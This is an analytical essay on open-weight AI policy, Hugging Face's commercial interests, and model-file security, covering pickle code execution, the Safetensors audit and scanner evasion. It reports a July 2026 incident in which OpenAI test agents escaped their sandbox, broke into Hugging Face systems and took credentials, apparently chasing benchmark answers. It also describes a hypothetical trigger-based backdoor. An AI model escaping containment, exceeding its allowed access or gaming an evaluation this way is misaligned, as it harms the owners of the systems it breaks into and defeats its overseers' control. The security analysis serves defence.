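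Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Companies that make fire doors profit from fire regulations, and buildings still need fire doors. Evidence that a lab would profit from a rule is a good reason to read the draft carefully and get an independent opinion, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real.

The usual remedy, exempting open models, has a further problem. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, disputes that open-source AI breaks up oligopolies and would hold it to the same standards as closed systems, with a narrow exception for non-commercial research. He has a point about the market, because the most popular open-weight models mostly come from very large companies. An exemption would help Meta and Alibaba as well as students who adjust their models.

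### The argument over extinction

In September 2026 the suspicion about motives spread to the subject of human extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Many people learned that AI researchers assign probabilities to human extinction, often 10 or 20% and sometimes far more. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put his above 10%.

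Chaumond doesn't appear to have written or reposted anything about these estimates or who makes them. Self-selection seems to explain the estimates better than commercial interest does. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, and journalists and surveys then ask people in AI safety for their estimates. Those people may be sincere, but their estimates may still be weak evidence of what experts in general believe. A critic could say that talk of extinction makes a product sound powerful and its open competitors sound reckless, and several of the most vocal people do work or have worked at closed labs. But commercial interest doesn't explain Coxon well, since he gave up his job and attacked the labs themselves.

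Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, complains instead that people make the number up. Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases. That is a good reason not to write "10%" into a law, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because nobody can check an estimate of 0.1% either.

### Hugging Face's own interest

The test of who profits also applies to Hugging Face, since its business depends on developers continuing to publish weights. In *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI*, Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini (July 2026) discussed the company passing $100 million in annual recurring revenue. A ban on large open-weight models would threaten that revenue and the value of Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in September.

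Rules for sites that host models could burden Hugging Face even more than rules for developers. In June, the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) proposed that the EU treat GitHub and Hugging Face as the "chokepoint" through which model files pass, and give them corresponding legal duties. At the end of July, the European Commission was examining a research report alleging that Hugging Face gave access to tools for making sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Brandstätter (2026), in *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*, wrote that the Commission had pointed to the Digital Services Act, which already covers online platforms, and to parts of the AI Act that were about to take effect.

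## Is it safe to host and release open models?

Open models raise two safety problems. A downloaded file can harm the computer that opens it, as an email attachment can, and a model that does no harm to its user's computer can still help that user hurt other people. Hugging Face's newer file format, Safetensors, is a good answer to the first problem. No file format helps with the second, which is the main subject of the debate over regulation.

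### Why opening a model file can run a program

For years most developers saved their models with pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Pickle can save almost any object because the file is a list of instructions for rebuilding it. Some instructions import a function by name, and others call that function with arguments the file supplies. Loading an ordinary model requires these instructions, but Python does not check that the function has anything to do with models, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as the file loads, before the user has typed a prompt.

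*Pickle Scanning*, a page in Hugging Face's Hub documentation, demonstrates this with a file that holds a short message for a friend. With one instruction added, the file prints a taunt when loaded and then still returns the message. A real attacker would not print a warning like this. According to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers have found malicious pickles on the Hub built for purposes that include stealing passwords and controlling the victim's machine remotely.

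Safetensors has no instructions at all. Nicolas Patry of Hugging Face developed it, and the company released it in September 2022. The format description on Docs.rs, a site for software documentation, gives this layout:

1. The first 8 bytes hold a whole number, N, which is the length of the header.
2. The next N bytes are the header, written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data. For each array of weights it gives a name, the type of number, the shape, and the positions where the data begin and end.
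3. The rest of the file is the raw numbers.

An array of 16-bit numbers with the shape 1 × 16 × 256 holds 4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each, so if it comes first in the data, it runs from position 0 to position 8,192. The loading program copies those bytes into memory and treats them as numbers. The file's author has no way to name or call a function. A bug in the loading program could still let an attacker in, but the program is small and does very little.

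This protects only the weights file. Some repositories also include Python code for an unusual network design, and Transformers will run it if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. Doing that for a stranger's model carries much the same risk as loading a pickle file.

### The audit

Hugging Face, together with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, had the security firm Trail of Bits check the format. Two of the firm's consultants spent a week on it in March 2023. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) reported ten problems in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, three of medium severity and none of high severity. In *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, EleutherAI stressed that the auditors had found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but conceded that nobody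 can prove a program has no flaws.

The most interesting problem was that the library ignored extra data at the end of a file. The auditors used this to make files that were valid both as Safetensors models and as ZIP archives, PDFs or models in another format. Two programs could then open the same file and load different models, so a company might test one and run the other. Hugging Face changed the library to reject such files, and by late April the auditors counted nine of the ten problems as resolved.

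One problem marked "resolved" was only mitigated. The script that converts pickles to Safetensors loaded the pickle unsafely, so a malicious file could compromise the computer of the person converting it. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, which the auditors accepted. They also advised eventually replacing JSON, because different programs interpret unusual JSON differently, but the format still has a JSON header in 2026. The audit was a week's work on one version, so it is modest evidence of safety, though such a simple format left less to check.

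### Wiz, and why the Hub still accepts pickle

In April 2024, when Hugging Face announced a partnership with the cloud security company Wiz, it explained why it had not banned pickle. The announcement is a company statement, though Hugging Face lists it among the articles that Chaumond's account has published.

Wiz's researchers used a pickle file to run their own code inside the closed-off environments where Hugging Face runs other people's models. Wiz warned that weaknesses of this kind could expose customers' data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft* reports that an attacker could take over the shared machines that run models or the shared system that builds and deploys applications. Pickle files therefore endanger the host as well as the people who download them. Hugging Face said it had fixed everything Wiz exploited.

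Hugging Face had considered banning pickle, doing nothing, or allowing it with scans and warnings, and chose the last "for now". Many developers used pickle for tests and other low-risk work, and preferred a familiar format. The company also complained in the announcement that large technology and security firms had left it to pay for most of the defences. It warned that pickle "may be unsupported in the near future", but the Hub still accepts it more than two years later.

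Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every upload. For pickle files, it also lists the functions each file would import, without running the file. The Hub shows this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face says the security firm Protect AI also scans public repositories, and the malware-checking service VirusTotal (2025) has described a similar collaboration. Hugging Face says its own scan is "not 100% foolproof".

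Scanning weights files for malicious code is hard because the code inside them is often harmless, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes in describing a tool from another partner, the software company JFrog. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PickleScan, the program behind the Hub's pickle scan, on 706 harmless files, and it flagged 177, about a quarter. The Hub had labelled 21 of the 706 unsafe, and PickleScan flagged all of those. The Hub had no valid scan result for the other 685, so the rate of false alarms may well be lower elsewhere. Still, people who see many false alarms learn to ignore real warnings.

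Attackers can also package a pickle so that PyTorch finds it but a scanner does not. Qin and colleagues tried three existing scanners on their examples of this, and none could read them. Their own tool caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.7% of the harmless ones, but they tested it on a benchmark they had built themselves.

Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) concluded that people who download models have "little to no protection" against malicious files. That seems a bit harsh, since recent versions of PyTorch refuse by default to call any function outside a short approved list. But Kellas and colleagues found that 15% of the pickle-only repositories they sampled contained a model that this setting would block. Some libraries turn the setting off so that their models will load.

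### How far Safetensors has spread

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hub repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The later count leaves out all older repositories, so the difference doesn't measure a change across all popular repositories, but it does suggest that most people who publish popular new models have stopped using pickle. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) reports that only 6.6% of models use Safetensors, which is hard to reconcile with the other two counts unless it covers a much wider set of models.

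The old pickle files will be around for a long time. Repositories that contained only pickles were still downloaded more than 400 million times a month in 2025.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool accounted for many of the adoptions of safetensors, but that most developers ignored the conversions it offered them.

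In April 2026 Hugging Face transferred Safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, as Chaumond announced. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) explains that the Linux Foundation, the PyTorch Foundation's parent, now holds the format's trademark, code repository and governance, so no single company controls them. Matt White, the PyTorch Foundation's chief technology officer, called Safetensors "a de facto standard" for open-weight models in the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). The transfer looks more useful now that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face.

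### What a file scan cannot find

A file can be safe to open and still contain a model that nobody should use. Suppose someone trains a programming model to write secure code unless the prompt mentions a certain bank, in which case it leaves a security hole. A scanner would find no suspicious imports, because the weights are just arrays of numbers. A tester would probably discover the problem only by happening to mention the bank. Safetensors can't help, because it checks only how the numbers are laid out.

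A closed model could have the same defect, and its customers would have even less chance of finding it. Outsiders can study open weights, but most users still have to trust the publisher.

### The case against releasing powerful models

No critic seems to have answered Chaumond by name, so the criticism here is of the position he shares with his company. The International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write for governments, gives the main reasons for worry: nobody can recall released weights, and users can remove a model's safeguards and run it unmonitored.

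These problems make each other worse. Suppose someone discovers, six months after a release, how to make the model plan attacks on water companies. The developer of a closed model can block such requests the same day, search its records for people who have already made them, and withdraw the model if necessary. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the dangerous one will keep their copies.

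The developer therefore has to be right before release, when it knows least about what the model can do. Other people will later give the model better tools and train it further, and some of its abilities may only show up then, when the developer can no longer reverse a mistaken release. It also takes very few people to do serious damage, and a million honest users do not offset the harm done by one who makes a dangerous virus. Amodei's call for tests before release relies on much the same reasoning.

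Closed models fail too, as defenders of open models often point out. People trick them into giving forbidden answers, thieves could steal the weights, and a lab can lose control of its own system. But this only shows that closed models are less safe than their makers would like. Their safeguards still stop some people from misusing them.

A better reply is that we should count only the risk that a release adds:

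added risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

If a search engine or an older open-weight model already gives the same help, a new model adds little risk. Added risk seems to be the right measure, and it must be close to zero for nearly all models on the Hub. The measure works less well for the most capable models, because the first open-weight model with some dangerous ability has nothing similar to compare it with. The baseline also shifts with each release, so ten releases might each add only a little risk over the one before but add a lot together.

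The remaining reply is that defenders need capable models under their own control. In July 2026 Hugging Face had to test this on itself.

### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a system of AI agents (models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own.

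OpenAI had been testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger internal prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. To measure the most the models could do, it had made them less likely to refuse and left out the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, only an internal server for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server's software and used it to get out of the test environment. Fortune (2026) reported that the software, Artifactory, comes from JFrog, which also supplies one of the Hub's malware scanners.

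The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions. They got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's processing software run their code, then collected credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Safetensors could not have stopped this, because the attack came through a dataset, not a weights file. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and found that the agents had reached some internal datasets and credentials, but saw no sign that they had tampered with public models.

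OpenAI first said the models were fixated on finding solutions to the test. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how OpenAI scored it. METR also found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Delangue said he believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Chaumond doesn't appear to have commented on the intrusion.

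Hugging Face first noticed the attack with the help of language models that sort through its security alerts. To work out what the agents had done, its engineers sent the logs to leading closed models. The providers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The engineers switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the credentials in the logs never left the company.

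One case shows that this can happen, and that an open-weight model was good enough for the job. We can't tell from it how often closed models fail defenders, or whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face also has the engineers and chips to run a very large model at short notice, and most hospitals don't.

The refusals may also be fixable. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more use of its models for security work. A company that joined such a programme in advance might not be blocked, though it would still have to send its logs to somebody else. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run themselves, but added that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

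The intrusion counts against the idea that powerful models are safe as long as a lab keeps them to itself. Agents had already used Artifactory to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage in early July, according to OpenAI's later technical report on the incident.

But the same incident also supports the case against open weights. It showed what very capable models may do when their safeguards are weakened. OpenAI weakened them deliberately for a test and could afterwards deactivate and encrypt the prototype. Anyone with the weights of an equally capable open model could remove its safeguards, and nobody could switch off all the copies.

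### Delangue at the United Nations

Delangue took the story to the UN Security Council on 23 September. He spoke by video at a meeting that France had called, where Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were also guests (Goodtech, *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »*, 2026). "The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," he said (Stanciuc, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*, 2026). By asymmetry he meant that attackers may have access to better AI than defenders, and that a few companies and countries have more access than everyone else.

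He asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and disclosure, including a duty to share full agent traces (records of what the agents did). This went further than the public reporting he had called for in the summer. Sharing the traces would help investigators a great deal, but somebody would first have to remove passwords and details of unfixed flaws.

He also argued that the world needs open-source AI "more than ever to defend itself", a much broader conclusion than his company drew in its July disclosure. He credited an Nvidia version of GLM-5.2, whereas the company had named only Z.ai's model in the disclosure. Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face three weeks earlier.

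Open weights clearly narrow the gap between a few companies and everyone else. Their effect on the gap between attackers and defenders depends on who the attackers are. The attackers in July already had stronger models with weakened safeguards, so an open-weight model could only help the defender. A small criminal gang has no such models, and a new release might help it more than it helps a hospital that takes months to install updates.

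In computer security, defenders can use the same model as attackers to find and fix their own weak points first, as Delangue said Hugging Face now does. Biological threats are much harder to defend against, because nobody can send out a software update against a new virus. We can therefore learn very little from the July intrusion about the biological risks of open models, where being unable to take back a release would matter most.
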